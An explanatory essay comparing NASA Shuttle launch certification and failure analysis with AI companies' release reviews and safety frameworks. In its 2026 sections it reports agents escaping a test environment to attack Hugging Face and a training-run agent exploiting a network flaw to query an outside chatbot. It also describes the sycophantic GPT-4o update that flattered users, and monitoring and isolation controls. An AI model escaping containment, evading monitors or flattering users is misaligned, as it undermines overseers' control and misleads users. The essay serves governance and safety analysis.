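# Shuttle Launch Waivers and Flight Readiness Reviews Compared with AI Release Decisions

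## How a Shuttle launch and an AI release are approved

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA, the United States space agency, flew with crews from 1981 to 2011. Before each flight, contractors and NASA managers had to certify in writing that their parts of the vehicle were ready, and a headquarters meeting called the flight readiness review had to accept those certificates. Companies that train large AI models now face a roughly similar decision with each release. They have to judge whether a complicated machine that they only partly understand is safe enough to release. The leading companies make that judgment under their own rules, which they publish as a safety framework. This policy states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards each capability requires.

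NASA lost two Shuttles and both crews. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff with seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed on an unusually cold morning, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, whose *Report to the President* (1986), published that June, explained how NASA had come to launch. Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and during the climb a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Managers learned of the strike while the crew was in orbit but judged that it did not endanger the flight. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the spacecraft broke apart over Texas, killing all seven aboard. Both flights had the required certificates,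 and any case for copying NASA's paperwork has to start from that fact.

### The flight readiness review

The Shuttle consisted of the winged Orbiter that carried the crew, a disposable External Tank and two reusable Solid Rocket Boosters. Rockwell International built the Orbiter and, through its Rocketdyne division, the main engines. Martin Marietta built the tank and Morton Thiokol the boosters. Three NASA centers supervised these firms. Johnson in Houston managed the Orbiter; Marshall in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the engines, tank and boosters; and Kennedy in Florida assembled the vehicle and launched it.

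NASA numbered its management tiers from the top down. Level I was headquarters, Level II the Shuttle program office at Johnson, Level III the project offices at the centers, and Level IV the contractors. Approval started at Level IV and moved up to Level I.

The Shuttle review process began when the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, the headquarters official who would chair the final review, issued a directive setting the dates. Each contractor then certified in writing that its element was ready to fly and gave the certificate to its supervising NASA project manager. Marshall's managers also presented their case to their center director, and Kennedy's center director chaired a review of the launch equipment. Every element of the program then certified to the program manager at Level II that it had finished manufacture, assembly, testing and checkout, and included the contractor's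 certificate. About two weeks before launch, the Associate Administrator chaired the flight readiness review. NASA's chief engineer, the program manager, the directors and project managers of the three centers, and senior contractor staff took part.

Because much could change in the two weeks between the readiness review and launch, a second body, the Mission Management Team, took charge of the vehicle 48 hours before launch. It remained responsible until the crew had left the Orbiter after landing and technicians had made the vehicle safe. One day before launch, the team held a structured meeting called L-1, which covered unfinished work, actions left over from the readiness review, new or continuing anomalies, and the weather at the launch site and the overseas emergency landing sites. Managers at Levels I and II also encouraged people to report new concerns between the meetings.

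Challenger's last flight was called 51-L. The 5 stood for fiscal year 1985, the 1 for a launch from Kennedy, and the L for the flight's place in that year's sequence. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the flight's approval almost day by day.

| Date | Step in the approval of 51-L |
|---|---|
| 13 December 1985 | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator (Level I), schedules the readiness review and the steps before it |
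| 2–8 January 1986 | Kennedy, the program manager and Marshall issue matching orders to Level III |
| 9 January | Joseph Kilminster signs Thiokol's certificate for the boosters (Level IV) |
| 15 January | Kilminster and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, sign the endorsement; the flight readiness review meets |
| 16 January | Arnold Aldrich, the program manager (Level II), issues the schedule for L-1 and the other Mission Management Team meetings |
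| 23 January | Moore declares 51-L ready, subject to open work, leftover actions and a satisfactory countdown |
| 25 January, 11:00 a.m. | L-1 meeting: no technical issues, all review actions closed |
| 27 January, 12:36 p.m. | The team calls off that day's launch because of crosswinds and polls its members on trying again within 24 hours |
| 27 January, 2:00 p.m. | The team hears a forecast in the low twenties Fahrenheit, discusses frozen drains and fire-suppression water, and proceeds |
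| 27 January, 5:45 and 8:45 p.m. | Thiokol and Marshall discuss the cold and the O-rings by telephone |
| 28 January | Launch |

The Commission found that NASA had followed its procedure for 51-L, but that the decision was flawed. Both findings hold because the paperwork Moore and Aldrich approved left out the O-ring trouble. Earlier flights had come back with eroded seals, but this was not mentioned in Kilminster's certificate of 9 January, the endorsement of 15 January, or anything else in the several inches of paper from the reviews. Thiokol's management and Marshall's project managers apparently did not regard the erosion as critical, which is probably why the issue stayed at their level.

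On the last evening, Thiokol's engineers objected by telephone to Marshall because the forecast temperature was far below any for which they had data. Stanley Reinartz, the manager of Marshall's Shuttle projects, testified that he had decided not to take the objection to Level II. An extra signature would not have fixed this weakness in the formal chain, because managers at every tier decided, based on their own opinion of a problem, whether to report it to the tier above.

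### Waivers, deviations and launch constraints

No Shuttle met every requirement that NASA had written for it, and NASA called the permitted exceptions waivers or deviations. A waiver is documented permission not to meet a requirement already in force, while a deviation, in NASA's strict usage, is granted before the requirement takes effect. A requirement takes effect when NASA puts it under configuration control, after which nobody may change it without formal approval.

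Suppose a rule requires a backup for every valve in a fuel line. If a project team sees during design that one valve will have no backup, and asks for relief before NASA locks the rule, it needs a deviation. If the team discovers the same gap in finished hardware, it needs a waiver. This use of "deviation" is narrower than the ordinary one, which covers any departure from a rule. A deviation shows an auditor that people knew of the shortfall when they settled the rule, whereas a waiver shows that the rule came first and the hardware failed to meet it. Repeated waivers against a single rule are a sign that either the rule or the hardware is wrong.

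A launch constraint is a recorded open problem, rather than a rule, that somebody must either resolve or answer with a sufficient rationale before the next flight. In practice, the terms "waiver" and "constraint" overlap. Mulloy, in the Commission's words, "regularly waived" a launch constraint on the booster seals for six flights in a row before 51-L, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of it. More loosely, a constraint can mean any reason not to launch, as it did when the Mission Management Team polled its members for constraints on 27 January.

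### An AI release in 2026

AI companies have no shared release procedure to compare with the Shuttle's. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compared their published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and described each as unique. The policies do share some elements, including a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections against it are ready, tests designed not to underestimate the model, a timetable for those tests, and some form of internal and external oversight. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its process in enough detail to follow step by step, and says the two reports at the center of it parallel those of its rival Anthropic.

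The sequence starts with capability tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The two thresholds are High, where a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical, where it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Testers try to extract as much as a capable attacker could, so they use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive," which may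 involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Staff compile the automated results in a Capabilities Report, and OpenAI weighs them with all the other evidence in a "holistic judgment" to reach its finding.

If a model has crossed a threshold, its safeguards are tested and the results go into a second document, the Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways this deployment could cause severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well that safeguard works, and assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. OpenAI considers harm caused by a malicious user separately from harm caused by a model acting on its own. The evidence can include how much effort hired attackers need to get past the model's refusals and how reliably monitors catch an agent that misbehaves.

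Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The leadership it advises appoints its members to one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to deploy and accepts any residual risk. Leadership may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

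The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executive. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee itself may also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. When OpenAI later restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms requiring directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of 20 concessions.

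The last step is to publish the system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. For major deployments, these should include the scope of testing, the results in each tracked area and the company's reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarize them.

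OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice. The framework requires the company to document why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. NASA's certificate for 51-L had no such clause. A clause limiting the certificate to temperatures above 53 degrees, the limit in Thiokol's initial written recommendation on the eve of launch, would have been useful.

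OpenAI's process resembles NASA's in outline, with evidence at the bottom and a single accountable official near the top. But Thiokol certified its boosters to a customer that could refuse them, whereas OpenAI's builders, testers, reviewers and decision-maker are all part of one company. The framework also does not provide for a signed certificate or a poll. NASA's experience gives little reason to think that either would be enough, but both record who took which position.

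### What changed during 2026

In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 18 August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The immediate reason was a model named Astra, which had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattack. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI publicly announced a finding from the first step of its procedure. Further tests had shown that Astra was at the Critical level, where OpenAI had placed no earlier model. The reason was that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on them in many systems with strong defenses, without a human directing it at every stage.

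By November the company was describing a process with more approval steps. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from research to use by employees and then to outside users, and it needs a safety review before each new stage. The post also mentions safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It confirms that OpenAI had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, just as a launch director scrubs a countdown.

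Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every deployment in scope. The November post is looser, with the company's determinations ones that "may be reviewed" with the group. This difference may only reflect the post's broader subject, though the wording doesn't make this clear. The post also covers research and internal use, and not every judgment there concerns a model within the framework's scope.

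OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations that will examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that, depending on the task, these assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

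The company has published every step in this sequence as policy. To learn whether it took each step for a given model, and how well, the public depends on system cards and company posts, and on press accounts and litigation for what those leave out. The Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the advisory group's reasoning are internal, although employees may ask for a summary. The framework assigns the final decision to the chief executive but does not describe a meeting for making it, so an informal call would satisfy the framework as well as a formal session.

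The strongest challenge to OpenAI's account is a November 2026 lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. These are allegations, and they concern testing more than release, but they show why a published procedure cannot replace a record that someone followed it.

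### Five questions to ask of a record

Mulloy told the Commission that everyone had known about the O-rings and that the concern was in the readiness record all the way up to L-1. The Commission checked the record and did not find it. Without that record, the Commission would have had to weigh one manager's memory against another's. The five questions below are a working test devised for this comparison, and neither NASA nor any AI developer uses it. The test evaluates the record rather than the decision, so a reckless launch could pass and a sound one could fail.

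1. Does the record date from before the launch? An account written after an accident has the outcome in it. A system card that comes out with the model passes; a blog post that explains an incident weeks later does not.

2. Does it name who decided? The endorsement for Challenger's boosters carried the names of Kilminster and Mulloy. "OpenAI Leadership" is the name of an office, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a delegate, and a record of an actual release would have to give the person.

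3. Does it give reasons and evidence? This is where the 51-L file failed, on the one subject that mattered. It held signatures and dates, and the reader learned nothing from it about why anyone thought the seals would hold.

4. Has it stayed unaltered? A signed sheet in a file is hard to change quietly, and a web page is easy. The rules need the same protection as the decisions made under them, because an auditor has to know which version was in force on the day. OpenAI promises a public changelog, within 30 days, for material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework.

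5. Can an outsider obtain it? The Commission could read NASA's readiness papers and question under oath the men who had signed them. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

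## Deciding which launches need a formal review

A Shuttle launch was a visible event with a date, and every launch went through the same certificates and meetings, so NASA never had to decide whether a flight was big enough to review. Approving 51-L took more than six weeks, from Moore's scheduling order to liftoff, even though the Shuttle had already flown 24 times. Managers could still argue about what to report to the review.

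An AI developer has no such event to go by. It may let its own staff use a model, try it on some users in one country, or call it a preview. It may retrain a model that the public already uses and swap in the new version overnight. Somebody first has to decide which of these counts as a launch, because a model judged out of scope never reaches the tests, reports and advisory groups. In five launches between 2022 and 2025, companies made that choice or rushed the review that followed it. Several of the people who described these launches had fallen out with OpenAI, so it matters whether each person spoke under oath, to a reporter, or for a company.

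### ChatGPT, the "research preview"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", an unfinished product on which it wanted feedback. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it on Twitter: "today we launched ChatGPT. try talking with it here" (Business Insider). Altman had reportedly approved the launch without notifying the company's board, according to Xataka On.

Helen Toner, who sat on that board, made the complaint public in May 2024, when she said on a podcast, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified under oath in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the board had "voiced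 extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication," as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied to Toner in 2024 that the company was disappointed she kept returning to these issues. He added that an outside review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman in 2023 over product safety or the pace of development. He did not say in that reply whether anyone had told the board about ChatGPT.

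Both women complained about a lack of notice, which doesn't show how much testing OpenAI did. Outsiders have little evidence beyond Altman's post and what directors recalled years later. OpenAI did not publish its first safety framework until December 2023, after the release. The label "research preview" described the company's intention, but members of the public could sign up and use the product, and the release set off the generative AI boom. A reviewer who classified the release by who could use it, rather than by what OpenAI hoped to learn, would have called it a public launch.

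### GPT-4 in India

In 2021 OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. They agreed, as Microsoft explained in a policy document, that a model meeting certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment," which would include use inside another company's product. Late in 2022, Microsoft gave some users of its Bing search engine in India answers from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, without the board's approval for the test.

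In February 2023, Bing's new chatbot was insulting users in the United States. *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to signs that Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India months earlier. Outsiders noticed that test before they knew which model was in it. Semafor described one piece of evidence already on a Microsoft forum, a post from a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed," and a reply from a customer service representative who did not seem to know what the user was talking about.

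Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, said that the chatbot ran in several markets for a year without a complaint. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft said in a statement to Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. The statement did not mention GPT-4 or the safety board.

The missing approval became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to *The New York Times*. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had run a "small flight" (a limited live test) with an early version of what became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

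*The New Yorker* returned to the episode in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in a press account that linked the Indian test to Altman's dismissal. These accounts attribute the decision to go ahead to Microsoft but don't name the individual who made it.

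Microsoft's confirmation makes this the best established of the five cases on the central point, that a review rule existed and the test did not go through it. The company's policy document can still list GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed, because a review before the 2023 public release is enough to make that true. By then, users in India had already received answers from the model. An auditor who asks only whether a model passed review will miss this. Auditors should also ask when the review took place and when the first outside user saw an answer.

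### A disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified by video about a different launch at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. She said Altman had once told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no," as reported by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, so she was not simply an enemy of his.

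Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave a similar account in her deposition and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo. SarkariForms reported her testimony that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department had said the model did not need the board's review before its launch in India. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and told others that none was required. When Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit boards, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. Schizer was giving an opinion on assumed facts and did not testify that they were true.

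The dates of this story and the Bing test don't match, although both involve India and a skipped review. Microsoft ran its test in 2022, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Either there were two contested launches in India, or someone has mixed them up. Murati's account is the stronger evidence about what Altman said, because she was describing her own conversation, whereas McCauley may have been repeating what she had learned as a director.

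The trial also provides limited evidence about safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, not whether a given model had needed a review.

Even so, the testimony identifies a document that every release process should produce when a model is exempted from review, which is a dated note from the lawyers stating which rule applied. The note would have proved the exemption if the lawyers had granted one, and its absence would otherwise have stopped the launch or at least prompted a question. NASA's waivers provided this kind of record when hardware fell short of a requirement. An exemption from review should be recorded too, because it sets aside every requirement the review would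 have checked.

### GPT-4o and the one-week review

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images, on 13 May 2024. The company already had its first Preparedness Framework, and nobody disputed that it covered the model. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, that version allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower after safeguards.

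In July 2024, *The Washington Post* cited three unnamed people who said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that staff had squeezed the new tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before those tests began. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

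OpenAI has also described a much longer effort, in which more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model for several months before deployment, according to the company's statement in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The two accounts can both be true, since outside testers may have tested early versions all spring while the staff who ran the catastrophic-risk tests had one week near the end. OpenAI published the system card in August, three months after launch. It gave the model a medium rating, so the model met the rule on paper.

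To be effective, a company's rule about which launches need a formal review should also set a minimum period between the final test results and the release. Requiring a review does not ensure that reviewers have enough time, so a better definition of "launch" would not have given GPT-4o's reviewers more of it. NASA at least scheduled its readiness review about two weeks before liftoff, which left time to act on the findings.

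### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a retrained version. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. Users posted examples within days, and Altman publicly acknowledged that the model had become too flattering. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a few days after withdrawing the update. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and this one went through the usual steps. The automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, but some of the expert testers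 who chatted with the model before launch reported that its behavior felt slightly off.

OpenAI therefore gave favorable numbers more weight than an unfavorable impression, a decision it later called wrong. The sycophancy came partly from training, where the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test had the same weakness because it also measured what users liked.

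This is the only one of the five cases in which the company volunteered a detailed account of the warning it had overridden. OpenAI wrote the account after the event and used "we" without identifying who made the decision. It also said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It promised to announce future updates whether or not it thought them subtle, and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the numbers look good.

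### What the rules count as a deployment

The wording of a scope rule determines which of these launches it would have covered. OpenAI's 2025 framework, published ten days before the sycophantic update, covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that an existing Safeguards Report doesn't already address. Its examples include important agents that only OpenAI's own staff use. Models that become Critical, the most dangerous level, during development need safeguards at that point, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

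This rule covers models in a broad range of settings but counts only a narrow set of harms. An update that makes a chatbot flatter its users would not obviously reach a threshold in any of the three tracked areas, so the developer could release it without the framework's full process and still break no rule.

California's frontier AI statute defines deployment more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. But large developers must periodically send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Google DeepMind went further in September 2025. It had been reviewing safety cases before external launches of models that reached its risk levels, and it extended those reviews to large-scale internal deployments.

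| Rule | What triggers it | What can fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's flight readiness review | Every Shuttle flight | No flight |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | A capable enough model, before first release or use in another product | A live test that staff do not regard as a release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A new or updated deployment that could reach an uncovered threshold | Harms other than the three it tracks |
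| California's statute (publication duty) | A new or substantially modified model offered to third parties | Internal use, which has a separate reporting duty |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 rule | External launch or large-scale internal use of a model at a set risk level | Small-scale internal use |
| OpenAI's staged reviews (November 2026) | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to the public | Possibly, changes made within a stage |

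A company may also fall under several rules at once. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework relies on the amount of computing power specified in a legal definition, while its Preparedness Framework does not. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how a finished model behaves after a little more training. The European rules address part of this problem by requiring OpenAI to revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also consider, at least every six months, whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

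### The staged reviews of November 2026

A rule that requires review only before release misses models that a company never plans to release. In July 2026, agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own in which models reached real organizations during evaluations.

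In its post of 18 November, OpenAI addresses this by starting the reviews earlier. The first comes before internal deployment, when employees begin to use a model for ordinary work, and the second before external deployment. Each must assess the model and its safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the stages in detail.

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust that alignment, or training a model to behave as its developers intend, will prevent harm by itself. The company trains its frontier models without internet access. It gives three reasons for tight controls this early. First, the models have not finished the safety training and checks required for release. Second, researchers sometimes run them at a scale no customer would. For example, OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work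 on a mathematical problem about fluid flow. Third, training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

Once deployed internally, a model is no longer isolated and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its actions. One test replays records of earlier work by Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model behaves in the same situations. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattack and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

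External deployment exposes the model to people who will try to make it do harm, so it requires further tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards. Outside organizations also test the most capable models. Staff examine the alerts that monitors raised during internal use, so that the final review includes evidence from real work that a laboratory test could not provide.

The rule's main strength is that its triggers are easy to observe. Anyone can check whether employees can use the model outside its isolated environment, regardless of how important they think the model is. If the rule had applied to Microsoft, it would have required a review of the Indian test, because users outside the company received the model's answers. It would also have required one for ChatGPT's launch, whatever OpenAI called it.

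The April 2025 update is a harder case because GPT-4o was already public, and a rule about moving between stages does not by itself determine whether a retrained version returns to the first stage. The rule covers the update if OpenAI treats each retrained version as a new model. If OpenAI instead reviews all versions as one product, the same mistake could happen again.

The reviews at the two boundaries also don't cover what happens inside the first stage. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before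 continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. That would move the first review from the end of research into the middle of it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still writing the framework for them.

### When a light review is enough

Requiring a full review of every change would be a bad rule, because developers adjust their models all the time and some of the adjustments are repairs. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, it first changed ChatGPT's standing instructions and then restored the older version. Both steps changed a product used by a vast number of people. A six-week review like the one for 51-L would have left the sycophantic version in place until June.

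Reviews also take money and time. Safety monitoring was expected to add 20 percent to OpenAI's computing costs during development, and eWeek predicted that customers would wait longer for new agents. OpenAI accepts that its new measures slow releases, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, and has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Extra reviews can also reduce safety. The several inches of paperwork for shuttle mission 51-L did not draw anyone's attention to the seals, and people who must approve fifty trivial changes a month will probably read the fifty-first less carefully.

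One argument for a lighter review is that a company can replace a hosted chatbot within a day, whereas a Shuttle cannot be called back after launch. This argument does not cover models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, anyone can download, because the company cannot recall those copies. Even when a company can withdraw a model, doing so does not help people who have already acted on its bad advice.

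A company can limit a release as a precaution. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft offered Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, only to selected customers in a private preview, after its testers reported "ugly" safety findings. ChatGPT was also called a preview in 2022, but it was open to the public. A rule that exempts previews from formal review would treat the two releases alike, so the exemption has to depend on who gets access and what testers have already found.

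A light process makes sense for changes that really are small. But nobody can be sure a change is small until someone has tested it, and the people who estimate its size beforehand are usually the ones who want to ship it. Microsoft called its Indian test a small flight, and OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle. Both descriptions may have been honest, because engineers tend to judge a change by how much they altered rather than by its effect on users, and a modest change to a reward can alter how a model talks to everyone. OpenAI's 2025 framework has the same problem where it covers minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, since a team that expects no gain has little reason to look for one.

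Two changes would remove most of this weakness without sending every repair to a committee. The first is to require at least a short review whenever the weights have changed, new people can use the model, or the model can reach systems it could not reach before. A launching team cannot reword its way around these facts. Restoring a version that has already passed review would be exempt. The second change is to have someone who is not responsible for the launch date sign each exemption and give a one-sentence reason. This would take a few minutes per launch, and for GPT-4 Turbo it would have given the court a written record in addition to Murati's account of what Altman had told her.

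## Listing what can fail in Critical Items Lists and AI risk registers

Launch reviewers need a list of what could go wrong. To build NASA's list, engineers took each part of the Shuttle, asked how it could fail, and traced the failure to its worst result. AI developers mostly work in the opposite direction, starting from the harms they fear and asking which abilities a model would need to cause them. NASA's approach left extensive records, including an entry for the booster joint that destroyed Challenger. The entry identified the right hazard, but listing it did not prevent the accident.

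### How NASA built an entry

Engineers call NASA's method failure modes and effects analysis. After Challenger, the Presidential Commission asked for an outside audit of how the agency used it. The National Research Council, which advises the United States government on science and engineering, did the audit, and its *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) explains the method before criticizing it.

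Contractors first divided each system into working units. They listed each unit's failure modes, or ways it could fail, such as leaking, jamming or breaking, and looked for the causes. They traced the effect of each failure on the subsystem, the mission, the crew and the vehicle, always assuming the worst case, and checked whether the unit had a backup. The worst effect determined the rating. Criticality 1 meant that the failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and 1R meant the same for a unit with a backup (the R stands for redundancy). Criticality 2 and 2R covered failures that could cause the loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else.

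Items in the top four ratings went on the Critical Items List because they did not meet a design rule that required nearly every subsystem to be at least fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. Technicians also had to be able to verify, on the ground and as far as possible in flight, that the backups worked. A project had to either redesign the item to comply or request a waiver and support it with a retention rationale, the written argument for keeping the item despite its risk.

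The council reprinted a sample entry from February 1982 for the shock struts in the main landing gear. The Orbiter had two struts, and neither had a backup. They were rated Criticality 1 because NASA would probably lose the vehicle if one broke on landing. The engineers' rationale covered design, testing, inspection and failure history. They calculated that a strut under the worst loading could survive one landing at 207,000 pounds and a sink speed of 9.6 feet per second. They cited a fatigue test that simulated the gear's working life and a visual check between flights. They also acknowledged that a nut had failed in drop tests and that they had redesigned it in steel. A skeptical reader could check most of this because it consisted of numbers and events.

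NASA did not apply the analysis to software or count human error as a cause of failure, and it exempted the Shuttle's main structure because it believed the structure was strong enough. It relied on a second method, hazard analysis, to cover such gaps. Staff started from a dangerous condition, looked for anything that could cause it, and classed each hazard as eliminated, controlled or an "accepted risk." The council found that staff usually copied the retention rationales into the hazard reports, so the second method added little to the first.

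### The booster joint, 1980 to 1983

Thiokol built each booster from steel segments stacked on end. Where two segments met, a tongue on one fitted into a slot on the other, and two O-rings, the second a backup, sealed the gap against hot gas. In 1977 Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint opened, although Thiokol's engineers had expected the pressure to squeeze it shut. They called this effect joint rotation.

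Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident how tests had revealed a problem with the second ring. Engineers had screwed a pressure gauge into a port between the two rings. As the joint opened, the space between the rings grew and the pressure there fell below that of the outside air. When the pressure in the case reached 700 or 800 pounds per square inch, the gauge returned to the outside pressure. Air had got past the second ring, so it must have come off its seat. Ray reported in October 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable, and he repeated the objection in memos that his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. Thiokol disputed the measurements.

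On 24 November 1980, NASA put the joint on the Critical Items List as 1R, a part with a backup, but the text of the entry contradicted that rating. According to the entry, nobody could verify the backup once the case reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, because joint rotation loosened the second ring. If the first ring failed after that point, nobody knew whether the second would seal again. When the Commission asked Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at the time of the accident, about the wording, he said he would call the joint a Criticality 1.

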